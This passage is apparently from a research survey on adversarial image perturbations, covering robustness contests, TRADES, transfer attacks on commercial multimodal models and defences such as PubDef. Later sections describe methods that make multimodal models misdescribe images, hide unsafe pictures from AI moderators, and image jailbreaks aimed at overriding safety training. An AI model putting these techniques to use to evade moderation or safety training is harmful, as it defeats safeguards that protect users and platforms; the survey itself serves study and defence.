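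The team's defence came third. It kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, which rounds the value down to 0, 64, 128 or 192, and passed the result to five adversarially trained networks. The team expected the rounding to remove a perturbation of 32, but a perturbation of that size can change the rounded result for any pixel value between 32 and 223. Their own attack still fooled this defence on 98% of pictures (last row of the first table).

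One defence added random noise and a rule aimed at a particular attack. The attack made most classifiers label pictures "jigsaw puzzle", so the defence used its second-ranked label whenever "jigsaw puzzle" ranked first. This raised accuracy against the attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, and the final defence labelled 85.1% of clean development pictures correctly. In the contest it still scored below 10%, like every entry outside the top two. The rule could add little there because the score depended on withstanding 48 attacks.

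### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

Neither CAAD nor the 2017 contest let attackers query the defences. Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge, who had devised the Boundary Attack, allowed queries in a NeurIPS 2018 contest they organised with colleagues from Google Brain and elsewhere. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) argue that generic transferred examples are much easier to defend against than attacks tailored to one model.

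An attack program could send a defence up to 1,000 versions of each picture and received only the label the defence gave each one. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of pictures 64 pixels wide in 200 classes, and the organisers collected new pictures for the tests. Defences had to give the same answer every time they saw the same picture, which ruled out random resizing. They also had to classify each picture without remembering earlier ones, so they could not detect an attack from its many similar queries.

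There was no fixed perturbation budget. Attackers tried to find the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that produced a wrong label, and defenders tried to make that distance as large as possible. For each picture, the organisers took the smallest successful change found by any of the five best untargeted attacks. The defence's score was the median over all pictures:

score(d) = medianₖ ( min_a ‖a(Iₖ) − Iₖ‖ )

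According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, if the defence mislabelled a picture before any attack, the distance for that picture counted as zero.

If the smallest distances for five pictures are 0, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 3.5, the score is the median, 1.2. Half of all pictures survive every attack up to the median distance, so the score is the budget at which the defence's all-or-nothing accuracy drops to 50%. The score doesn't measure how fragile the weakest pictures are, so in the example it would still be 1.2 if the second distance were 0.

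A full test of 100 attacks against 100 defences, with 200 pictures and 1,000 queries per picture, would have required the defences to answer two billion queries. At the permitted 40 milliseconds per query, that would have taken 925 days on one graphics processor. The organisers therefore tested all the entries on a few pictures, dropped the weaker half, and repeated this with more pictures until ten attacks and ten defences remained. This needed at most 82 days of computing. The final ranking used 500 secret pictures.

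The contest ran from July to November 2018 and drew 352 participants in the defence track, 96 in the untargeted track and 63 in the targeted one. Together they made well over 3,000 submissions.

### TRADES

A team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University won the defence track with a form of adversarial training called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive it by splitting a network's errors under attack into two parts:

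robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean pictures that the network mislabels. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary.

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, the correct label changes every 0.1, and an attacker can move a number by 0.1. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no natural error, but the attacker can fool it on every input, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

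TRADES trains a network f to minimise the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

over the training pictures. L is the loss, y the correct label, and x′ any altered copy of x within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second penalises the network if its output changes between the clean picture and the altered copy that differs most from it. Ordinary adversarial training instead compares the output for x′ with the correct label. In TRADES, a network that mistakes a cat for a dog still lowers the second term by giving the same answer for every altered copy, while the first term pushes it towards the right answer.

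To find x′, the training program adds a tiny amount of random noise to the clean picture and then takes several gradient steps. The noise is necessary because the second term is at its minimum at the clean picture, so its gradient there is zero and the first step would have no direction.

The factor 1/λ sets how much weight TRADES gives to robustness. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18. Accuracy under a 20-step white-box attack with a budget of about 8 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and 1/λ set to 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under attack and 84.9% on clean pictures. Ordinary adversarial training of the same network design had reached 47.0% under attack and 87.3% on clean pictures. Extending the attack on the TRADES network from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the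 20-step result was not due to stopping the attack too early.

For the contest, the team trained three ResNets of different depths and added their logits, giving half the weight to the deepest. Zhang and colleagues report that the entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean perturbation distance. The contest ranked defences by the median, so this figure is not the official winning margin.

The next two entries also used adversarial training. Team Wilson, which came second, trained on perturbations computed on its own network and on others. It stopped each transferred attack once the picture fooled a partly defended model, so pictures that were harder to attack received larger changes. The team found that transferred examples made without this early stop did not help. Team JeromeR, which came third, trained its network on the closest adversarial example it could find for each picture, rather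 than the most damaging one within a fixed limit on perturbation size.

### Surrogates combined with boundary search

JeromeR won the untargeted attack track with a method that uses surrogates only to choose directions. For each picture, it works as follows:

1. Compute perturbations on 11 surrogates with two white-box attacks, and keep only the direction of each.
2. Move away from the original picture along each direction, in ever larger steps, until the victim's label changes.
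3. Find the point where the label changes more exactly by repeatedly halving the interval.
4. Take the closest adversarial example found and improve it with the Boundary Attack.

Each halving takes one query, and ten of them narrow the interval by a factor of about 1,000. If a search took 15 queries per direction, the 22 directions would use 330 of the 1,000 queries and leave the rest for the last step. A pure Boundary Attack would have to find a good direction by chance.

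The other leading attack teams used surrogates too. Petuum-CMU, which won the targeted track, combined three gradient attacks on networks it had trained with TRADES. Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong came second in the untargeted track with a random search that started from a transferred picture. They reduced the search from 12,288 pixel values to 300 by drawing noise on a coarse grid, enlarging it and placing it over the centre of the picture, where the main object usually is. They also used the search's successful steps to determine which parts of the grid to change most.

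Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl came second in the targeted track. They biased the Boundary Attack towards smooth noise and, slightly, towards a surrogate's gradient. Most teams had trained their own surrogates, but Brunner and Diehl used only the two baseline networks the organisers supplied. A poor surrogate does less harm in such an attack because the attacker can use the victim model's outputs to correct the surrogate's errors.

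JeromeR found that adversarially trained surrogates gave better directions for perturbing images. The team illustrates this with one picture and an adversarially trained DenseNet-161 as the victim. The picture needed a much smaller change to reach the victim's decision boundary when the change followed the gradient of a robust ResNet-101 than when it followed the gradient of a standard one. Petuum-CMU likewise found that the best surrogates balanced clean accuracy and robustness.

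Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Perturbations computed on a standard network lowered an adversarially trained victim's accuracy only from 85.5% to 84.4%, while perturbations computed on the TRADES network lowered it to 66.0%. A defender who tests a robust network only with examples from standard surrogates will therefore greatly overestimate its robustness. The results do not show that robust surrogates are better against every kind of network, because all these victims were adversarially trained.

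### The organisers' white-box checks

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues attacked the three best defences and two baseline networks using four gradient-based attacks with full access to the weights. The three defences had improved substantially on the baselines under the contest's rules, but only a small part of that improvement remained when the attacks had full access.

The winning attacks had also improved. With 1,000 queries per picture, they came much closer to the white-box attacks' results than the baseline attacks had in the first round. The smallest perturbations that succeeded against the winning defences were clearly visible on pictures of a lighthouse and a bus, though not enough to mislead a person, and hard to see on a picture of a parking meter. Targeted perturbations were much larger and contained recognisable parts of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of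 pizza. This fits the view that targeted attacks on robust networks have to add real features of the target.

The scores support a ranking of defences against attackers who get 1,000 labels per picture and face no risk of detection. They are weaker evidence of general robustness, as the white-box tests showed. They also do not measure absolute safety, because better attacks would find smaller changes and lower every defence's score.

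### Allowing any image

All these contests measured an attack by how little it changed a given picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on the changes. A defence had to tell birds from bicycles, and an attacker could submit any image, including a new photograph, as long as the human judges all agreed on what it showed.

The defence could also abstain, but the organisers required it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a secret set of clean images so that it couldn't abstain on everything. A single confident mistake would break it. Attackers would receive the defence's code and weights. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and attackers would share the rest. Every new defence would also have to withstand all the adversarial images that earlier attackers had submitted.

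Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One estimated gradients from the model's outputs, another shifted and rotated the pictures, and the third was the Boundary Attack. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page gives each defence's accuracy on the 80% of pictures about which it was most confident:

| Defence | Clean | Shifts and rotations | Estimated gradients | Boundary Attack |
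|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Qin and Uesato claimed to have solved the warm-up. According to the project page, the organisers are checking that claim and preparing the full contest. The page lists no results from a full contest.

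A perfect score in the warm-up is much weaker evidence of robustness than 90 days without a confident mistake. The defenders knew the three attacks in advance, and Brown and colleagues had warned that many entries would be tailored to those attacks and fail against others. The task was also far easier than ImageNet, because models only had to distinguish two very different classes and could skip a fifth of the pictures. Even so, the ordinary network's results show that an easy task does not make a model robust.

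### Human judges and published defences in 2021

Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran two contests in 2021 in which teams submitted only attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes the one that set no perturbation budget. Teams altered ImageNet pictures without access to the target models. In the last qualifying stage, the targets were three large undefended networks, including a vision transformer, and each picture was padded and blurred before being passed to them.

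The final used 5,000 original pictures. Five annotators compared each successful altered picture with its original, decided by majority whether it still showed the same thing, and rated its quality on a five-level scale. A picture earned up to one point, or none if its meaning had changed.

The team AdvRandom won with 2,210 of a possible 5,000 points, ahead of GoodAdv with 2,114. Although the rules allowed any change, AdvRandom used ordinary bounded perturbations. It combined momentum, random resizing and the blurred gradient of the translation-invariant attack, all published by 2019. The team added its own way of choosing the perturbation budget for each picture. It tried budgets from 4 to 64 in turn and stopped once a separate group of eight networks gave the correct label a probability below 1%.

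GoodAdv came second although it had fooled the models on only 46% of pictures in the first stage, while the team that finished fourth had fooled them on 95%. GoodAdv mainly altered fine detail, where people notice changes less. The final ranking therefore reflects both transfer and appearance. AdvRandom's pictures received an average of only 2.85 out of 5, with a zero for any picture whose meaning had changed. That average and its total score imply that about 78% of its pictures fooled the model. Undefended networks were evidently still easy to fool by transfer in 2021, but the attacks often visibly degraded the pictures.

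The contest's size is uncertain. Chen and colleagues count around one hundred teams that submitted entries, while *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winning team's paper, gives 1,559 teams. The larger number may include teams that registered but never submitted.

In the other contest, teams attacked published defences with full access to their weights. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack entered in that contest and compares it with AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for measuring robustness. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the new attack lowered the measured accuracy from 65.88% to 65.78%, using less than a tenth of the computation for network outputs and about a sixth of the computation for gradients. On four other defences, the two attacks' results also differed by no more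 than 0.1 percentage points. The new attack mainly saved time against these defences, whereas an attack designed around TSAIL's denoiser had broken that earlier defence completely.

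## Do transfer attacks work on commercial systems today?

Early tests on commercial services were small, or used classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves on a company's platform. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested the companies' own models on a much larger scale, using many combinations of surrogate model and attack method against image-recognition services from Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Baidu. The researchers wanted to see which laboratory findings still applied.

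Several rules that held among laboratory models failed against the commercial services. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler models usually make better surrogates, but simple surrogates did not reliably help against these services, and no network design was best throughout. This may be because the services' designs, training images and labels probably differed from the surrogates' in many ways at once.

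Some attacks continue until the surrogate's logit for the wrong label leads by a set margin, because researchers expected a larger margin to improve transfer. Mao and colleagues also found that the gap between the surrogate's probabilities mattered, rather than the gap between its logits. A logit lead of 5 gives a probability gap of almost 99 points when there are only two labels (99.3% and 0.7%), but only about 13 points when there are 1,000 labels and the other 999 all trail by 5.

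They also found that a perturbation's Euclidean length affected transfer more than the size of its largest single change did. So two attacks with the same budget ε can differ in strength, because one may use more of that budget across the picture.

### From labels to descriptions

Many commercial systems now use multimodal language models, which accept pictures along with text and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model writes its answer from those features. The attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose from, so a targeted attack uses a second photograph as its target and tries to make the model describe that photograph instead.

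The usual surrogates are public encoders such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to give a picture and its caption similar features. If f(x) stands for the encoder's features for a picture x, and x_t is the target photograph, the attack looks for a perturbation δ that maximises

cos(f(x + δ), f(x_t))

without changing any pixel value by more than ε. With several surrogates, it maximises the average. The attacker hopes that the victim's encoder, which outsiders cannot inspect, has learned similar features.

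*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) showed that transfer attacks work on open models such as LLaVA. Commercial models were harder to fool. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023) reported that even an untargeted attack, which is easier than a targeted one, had only a 22% success rate against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced M-Attack, which was a large step forward. They noticed that perturbations that failed to transfer often looked like evenly spread noise with no recognisable detail. At each step, M-Attack therefore takes a random crop of the picture, enlarges it, and moves its features towards those of the target. The perturbation has to work at many positions and sizes, as with random resizing, and this favours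 details that resemble parts of the target.

M-Attack compares only one summary of each picture. Encoders like CLIP also divide a picture into square patches and compute features for each. Feature optimal alignment, or FOA, uses both. Jia, Gao and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025). FOA sorts each picture's patches into K groups with similar features, then decides which groups in the altered picture should move towards which groups in the target. It does this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from several sources to several destinations. The attack minimises

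Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · (1 − Sᵢⱼ)

where Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between group i of the altered picture and group j of the target, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight of that match. The weights for each group add up to 1/K.

Suppose each picture has two groups. The altered picture's first group has similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the target's first and second groups, and its second group has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5. If distance is 1 minus similarity, matching first with first and second with second gives an average distance of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.35, while the opposite matching gives ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.55. FOA uses the matching with the smaller average distance and changes the pixels to make the matched groups more alike.

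This rule forces every group to match something, even a patch of sky when the target contains no sky. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) loosened the rule for groups without a good counterpart. Its method, IAU-FOA, also computes gradients on copies of the picture with altered brightness and colour balance. In a test on 100 pairs of pictures and six commercial models, it succeeded 85.5% of the time. The rate was 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, and 69.2% without any matching of patches. Restoring the strict matching rule lowered the rate by only about four points.

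Other recent attacks also adapt ideas first tried on classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) matches features from the encoder's inner layers as well as its last one. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) uses several of the last layers and penalises perturbations that work much better on some surrogates than on others. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao et al., 2026) smooths the gradient, much as the translation-invariant attack did in 2019. The smoothing helped against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 but slightly reduced success against Gemini 3 Flash. Momentum still makes a large difference, raising the average success rate over three commercial models from 38% to 60% in the same paper's test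 on 100 pairs.

### Results from 2026

These four papers use nearly the same main test. The originals are 1,000 pictures from the 2017 contest, and the targets are 1,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The perturbation budget is 16. The victim describes both the altered picture and the target photograph, and another language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5.

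In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five recent commercial models. They compared it with two other attacks from 2026: M-Attack-V2, which makes M-Attack more stable by averaging over several crops, and MPCAttack, which combines encoders trained in different ways.

| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
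| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

With 1,000 pairs per model, IAU-FOA's lead is far too large to be due to chance. The differences between companies are also large, especially for the two older attacks.

IAU-FOA does not query the victim model while it alters a picture, but the researchers chose its settings by testing them on six earlier commercial models. On those six, it averaged 75.0% over the full 1,000 pairs. The researchers did not tune it on any of the five models in the table, so 66.7% is a better estimate of how the attack would do against a new release.

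The tuning results also show why small tests need caution. The attack averaged 85.5% on the same six models with the 100 pairs used to choose its settings, more than ten points higher than with 1,000 pairs. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers used the same 100 pairs for every model and an easy sample would raise all six rates. Choosing the settings that did best on those pairs may explain some of the rest.

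All four papers tested GPT-5.4 and reran some of the same older attacks, so their results can be checked against each other.

| Attack on GPT-5.4 | Jia and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 21.9% | 23.4% | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| FOA | 29.6% | 27.3% | 27.6% | 35.0% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 38.3% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 46.5% |
| MPCAttack | 39.0% | not tested | 38.3% | 43.5% |
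| The paper's own attack | 67.2% | 44.5% | 60.8% | 77.2% |

For each of the four older attacks, the rates in the first three papers differ by at most 2.3 points. Nie and colleagues got higher rates for all four. Their test may have been slightly easier, perhaps because of the random choice of targets or the settings of the rival attacks, so it may explain part of the ten-point lead of their own attack, O-Attack, over IAU-FOA. It is safer to compare each new attack with M-Attack-V2 in the same paper. O-Attack beat M-Attack-V2 by 31 points, IAU-FOA by 29, the attack by Wang and colleagues by 24, and the one by Yuan and colleagues by 7.

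On a wider range of ten commercial models from different companies, including Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5, O-Attack averaged 77.1%, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack and 44.0% for FOA using the same three CLIP surrogates. Nie and colleagues measured the size of the perturbations for six of these models. O-Attack's had a smaller Euclidean length than those of M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack, so larger perturbations cannot explain its lead over those two.

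Newer models are not always harder to fool. On the same pairs, the success rate of the attack by Wang and colleagues fell from 92.5% against GPT-4o to 60.8% against GPT-5.4, and M-Attack's fell from 68.1% to 23.0%. But the attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded more often against Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than against Claude 4.6 (69.2%). Jia and colleagues found similarly mixed results with IAU-FOA. Its success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The companies have not published enough about their encoders to explain these differences.

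M-Attack's 68.1% success rate on GPT-4o is also well below the "over 90%" that the original paper's title claims for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The two tests may have used different samples, model versions or definitions of success.

Most of these rates depend on a fairly large budget. Yuan and colleagues varied the budget on 100 pairs and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. O-Attack's averages cover six commercial models, so the two columns show only how each attack's average changes with the budget.

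| Budget | Attack by Yuan and colleagues, three models | O-Attack, six models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0% | not tested |
| 8 | 28.3% | 47.7% |
| 12 | not tested | 67.3% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| 32 | 80.0% | not tested |

An attacker can also use a multimodal model's answers to decide where to change the picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack that covers parts of the picture, observes how the model's answers change, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that affect them most. The paper reports success rates of up to 93% when the answers come from an open model and up to 97% when they come from the victim model. These are the best results of several tests, so they are not comparable with averages such as 66.7%.

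### What counts as a success

The similarity threshold affects the reported success rate more than most improvements to the attacks do. The attack that Yuan and colleagues published in May 2026 succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 46.9% of pictures at the usual threshold of 0.5, 72.3% at 0.3, and 3.3% at 0.9, with the same pictures and model descriptions each time.

The judge's instructions help explain this range. Wang and colleagues told their judge to focus on the main subject and ignore minor differences in detail. A score of 1 means the descriptions are nearly identical in meaning, and 0.8 to 0.9 means they are closely related and have the same subject. A picture can therefore pass at 0.5 if the model's description has roughly the right kind of scene but many wrong details. The instructions also allow a high score when one description adds information that doesn't contradict the other, so a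 description that mixes the target with the original picture might pass too.

A threshold of 0.9 is so strict that some perfect attacks would fail, because a model may describe the same photograph differently on two occasions, mentioning the market stalls once and the shoppers the next time. Interpreting the 3.3% requires knowing how often two separate descriptions of the unaltered target score above 0.9.

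With a low threshold, a failed attack can count as a success. Yuan and colleagues also ran four older attacks on 100 pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, these succeeded on at most 1% of pictures against each of the six standard closed models, and on 9% to 16% against Gemma 3, an open model from Google. At 0.3, three of the four reached between 54% and 68% on Gemma 3 but stayed at 8% or below on all six closed models. The older attacks may have worked unusually well on Gemma 3, or its descriptions may have been vague enough to match many photographs. Scoring Gemma 3's descriptions of the unaltered originals would settle the question, because any "success" on those would be a false alarm.

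The researchers also checked their results by counting how many keywords from the target appeared in the model's description, instead of asking a judge to rate similarity. They used three thresholds for success, which required one keyword, most of them or all of them. Every attack did worse as the threshold rose. Their attack still beat M-Attack-V2 in most cases, so the ranking of the attacks is more reliable than any single success rate.

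The right threshold depends on what an attacker wants. Making a model describe a kitchen as a market may require changing only the main subject it reports, but making it misread a name or an amount on a document requires control over exact details. Yuan and colleagues designed their attack for natural photographs and warn that it may not suit pictures with a lot of text.

### Questions, moderation and reasoning

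People often ask multimodal models specific questions about pictures instead of requesting descriptions, so Nie and colleagues altered 300 pictures from a visual question-answering dataset and asked six commercial models the accompanying questions. The models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the unaltered pictures to 29.3% with M-Attack and 16.1% with O-Attack.

This test has no similarity threshold, but it measures a weaker effect because any wrong answer counts. M-Attack halved the models' accuracy, whereas on nearly the same group of models it had produced the target description for only 39.7% of pictures. As with classifiers, it is easier to make a model give a wrong answer than to make it give a specific answer chosen by the attacker.

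The same researchers tested whether perturbations could hide harmful content from an AI moderator. They asked two models whether pictures from UnsafeBench, a collection of unsafe images, contained a specified kind of content. Averaged over four categories, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unaltered pictures but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often described the altered pictures as harmless scenes. The experiment shows that one general-purpose model is a poor safeguard against someone who prepares pictures in this way. It did not test a system that combines several detectors with human review, as a large platform may do.

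Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reliably protect it from these attacks. Yuan and colleagues tested three models with and without reasoning. Their attack succeeded slightly more often against GPT-5.4 with reasoning (46.1%) than without it (44.5%), and slightly less often against Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning (74.0%) than without it (76.8%). The success rate against Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation corrupts the visual information before reasoning begins, so the model reasons from the wrong evidence.

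### Images meant to override safety training

A different kind of attack optimises an image, whatever it appears to show, to make a model comply with requests that its safety training should lead it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether such images transfer between more than 40 open models.

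The images worked on the models they were made for, including groups of models attacked together, but almost always had little or no effect on others. Sharing an image encoder or language model did not help. The researchers found partial transfer only between nearly identical models, such as versions of one model saved at different points in its training. Attacking a larger group of models very similar to the target improved transfer, but outsiders have no such group for a closed commercial model.

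This does not necessarily contradict the high success rates above, because the two kinds of attack rely on different things. An attack on a description moves a picture's features towards those of another real photograph, whose content any good encoder has to represent. An attack on safety training has to make the language model give a particular response, which may depend on how that model interprets the encoder's output. The moderation results do not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because the perturbations in those tests changed what the models recognised in the picture and did not have to make them comply with a forbidden request.

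Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) give a more formal explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on the input, which all models share, from attacks on a model's internal representations, which each model arranges differently. Suppose two networks always give the same answers, but the second stores its features in a rotated form and reverses the rotation later. A change to the pixels affects both networks' answers equally. A change to the first network's features has a different effect when copied into the second, because the same numbers represent different features there.

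The researchers argue that image jailbreaks behave like the second kind of attack, on representations, because the language model receives the picture only as internal features. In their experiments, representation attacks worked well on the models they were made for but failed to transfer between image classifiers or between language models. They could transfer between multimodal models whose internal features were sufficiently aligned, which fits the partial transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues found between near-identical models.

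*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor transfer more to the attack methods than to the models. It reports that image jailbreaks tend to lie in sharp regions of the loss, where a small change in the model's weights is enough to make them fail. The images also depended too heavily on features from a few layers and on fine patterns with little visual meaning. Correcting for this improved transfer. The two explanations are compatible. If sharpness is the main obstacle, better methods may overcome it, as they did for targeted attacks on classifiers, but progress against unfamiliar models may remain limited if the main obstacle is differences in internal representations.

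### Use by real attackers

The successes against commercial multimodal models come from researchers' tests, and there is little public evidence that criminals use transferable image perturbations. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, argue that attackers usually defeat machine learning systems by simpler means. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector and found basic tricks such as cropped or blurred logos. That evidence predates the recent attacks on multimodal models, and it cannot rule out unnoticed attacks, because a successful perturbation may look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

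The effort required is unlikely to be the main obstacle. O-Attack takes about four minutes per picture on a single consumer graphics card, and Nie and colleagues have published their code, as have Jia and colleagues. An attacker still needs a reason to prefer a perturbation over an easier method. Hiding prohibited pictures from an automated moderator is a plausible reason, because the pictures have to remain recognisable to people.

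Artists are one group outside research who use transferred perturbations. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) slightly alters a digital artwork so that its features resemble those of a different style. This is meant to stop image generators from learning to imitate the artist. The artist relies on the alteration transferring from a public model to the imitator's, and has to publish first, so the imitator can adapt. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that simple steps, such as enlarging the picture with ordinary software before training on it, considerably weakened Glaze and similar tools.

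## How well can models now be defended against transferred and direct attacks?

Some defences aim to withstand only adversarial images made on other models, while others must also withstand direct attacks by someone who has the defended model's weights. Adversarial training gives some protection against both, but it lowers accuracy on clean images, which has led some researchers to design defences against transferred images alone.

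### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an attacker downloads public models for the same task as the victim model, uses one of them to alter a picture and submits the result to the victim. The attacker cannot see the victim's weights, train a surrogate or send long series of queries. To stop other attacks, the defender relies on ordinary security measures, such as returning only the top label and watching for suspicious queries.

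Under these assumptions the attacker has a finite list of options, one for each combination of public model and attack method. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the defender wants high accuracy and the attacker wants low accuracy. In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate network against each combination and picks one at random. Suppose there are two combinations, and each network labels 95% of pictures correctly against the one it trained on but only 50% against the other. Both players then do best by choosing each option with equal probability, which gives an average accuracy of 72.5%. In a test with four public models and projected gradient descent, the best probabilities gave an accuracy of 73.0%.

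Training a single network against all four attacks worked much better. Its training minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y)

where L is the loss, f the network, x a clean picture with the correct label y, xᵢ the copy altered by attack i, and πᵢ the probability that the attacker chooses that attack. With equal probabilities, the network labelled between 90.4% and 96.3% of the pictures correctly, depending on the attack. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the best strategies for this version of the game, but drawing one attack at random at each training step worked about as well as more elaborate rules.

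PubDef resembles ensemble adversarial training, but it never attacks the network being trained, so it can generate all the adversarial images in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that training with PubDef for 50 passes through the data takes about half as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

PubDef needs only a few public models, as long as they were trained in different ways. The researchers sorted them into four groups: ordinary training, adversarial training with a cap on the change to each pixel, adversarial training with a cap on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and training on corrupted images. They took one model from each group for CIFAR-10, and one from each of three groups for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where public models trained with a Euclidean cap were scarce. Using all 24 available models instead of four raised accuracy under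 attack by only about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much.

They then tested PubDef against 264 attacks, made with 11 methods on 24 public models. The table gives each defence's accuracy on clean pictures and its worst-case score under attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
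|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | not tested | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | not tested | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

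PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. The most damaging of the other attacks lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points on the CIFAR datasets and 7.6 points on ImageNet, compared with the attacks used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transfer attacks may be much more alike than researchers had assumed.

Each worst-case score in the table uses the same attack on every picture, so an attacker who could pick the best of the 264 attacks for each picture would probably do better. Attacks on several surrogates at once were no stronger than the best single-surrogate attack, but the researchers tried only three groups of four surrogates and left more advanced ensemble attacks for later work.

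PubDef offers little protection against attacks outside its assumptions. A direct attack with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack reduced it to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per picture, while the adversarially trained network kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to each incoming picture raised those figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, but lowered PubDef's accuracy on clean pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%, removing most of its advantage there. An attacker might cancel some of the noise by repeating queries and averaging the answers.

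Sitawarin and colleagues add that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps on labels collected from the victim model. PubDef is also unsuitable for a model that runs on customers' devices, because attackers can extract the weights. It suits a company that can protect its weights, limit queries and accept some remaining risk from well-funded attackers.

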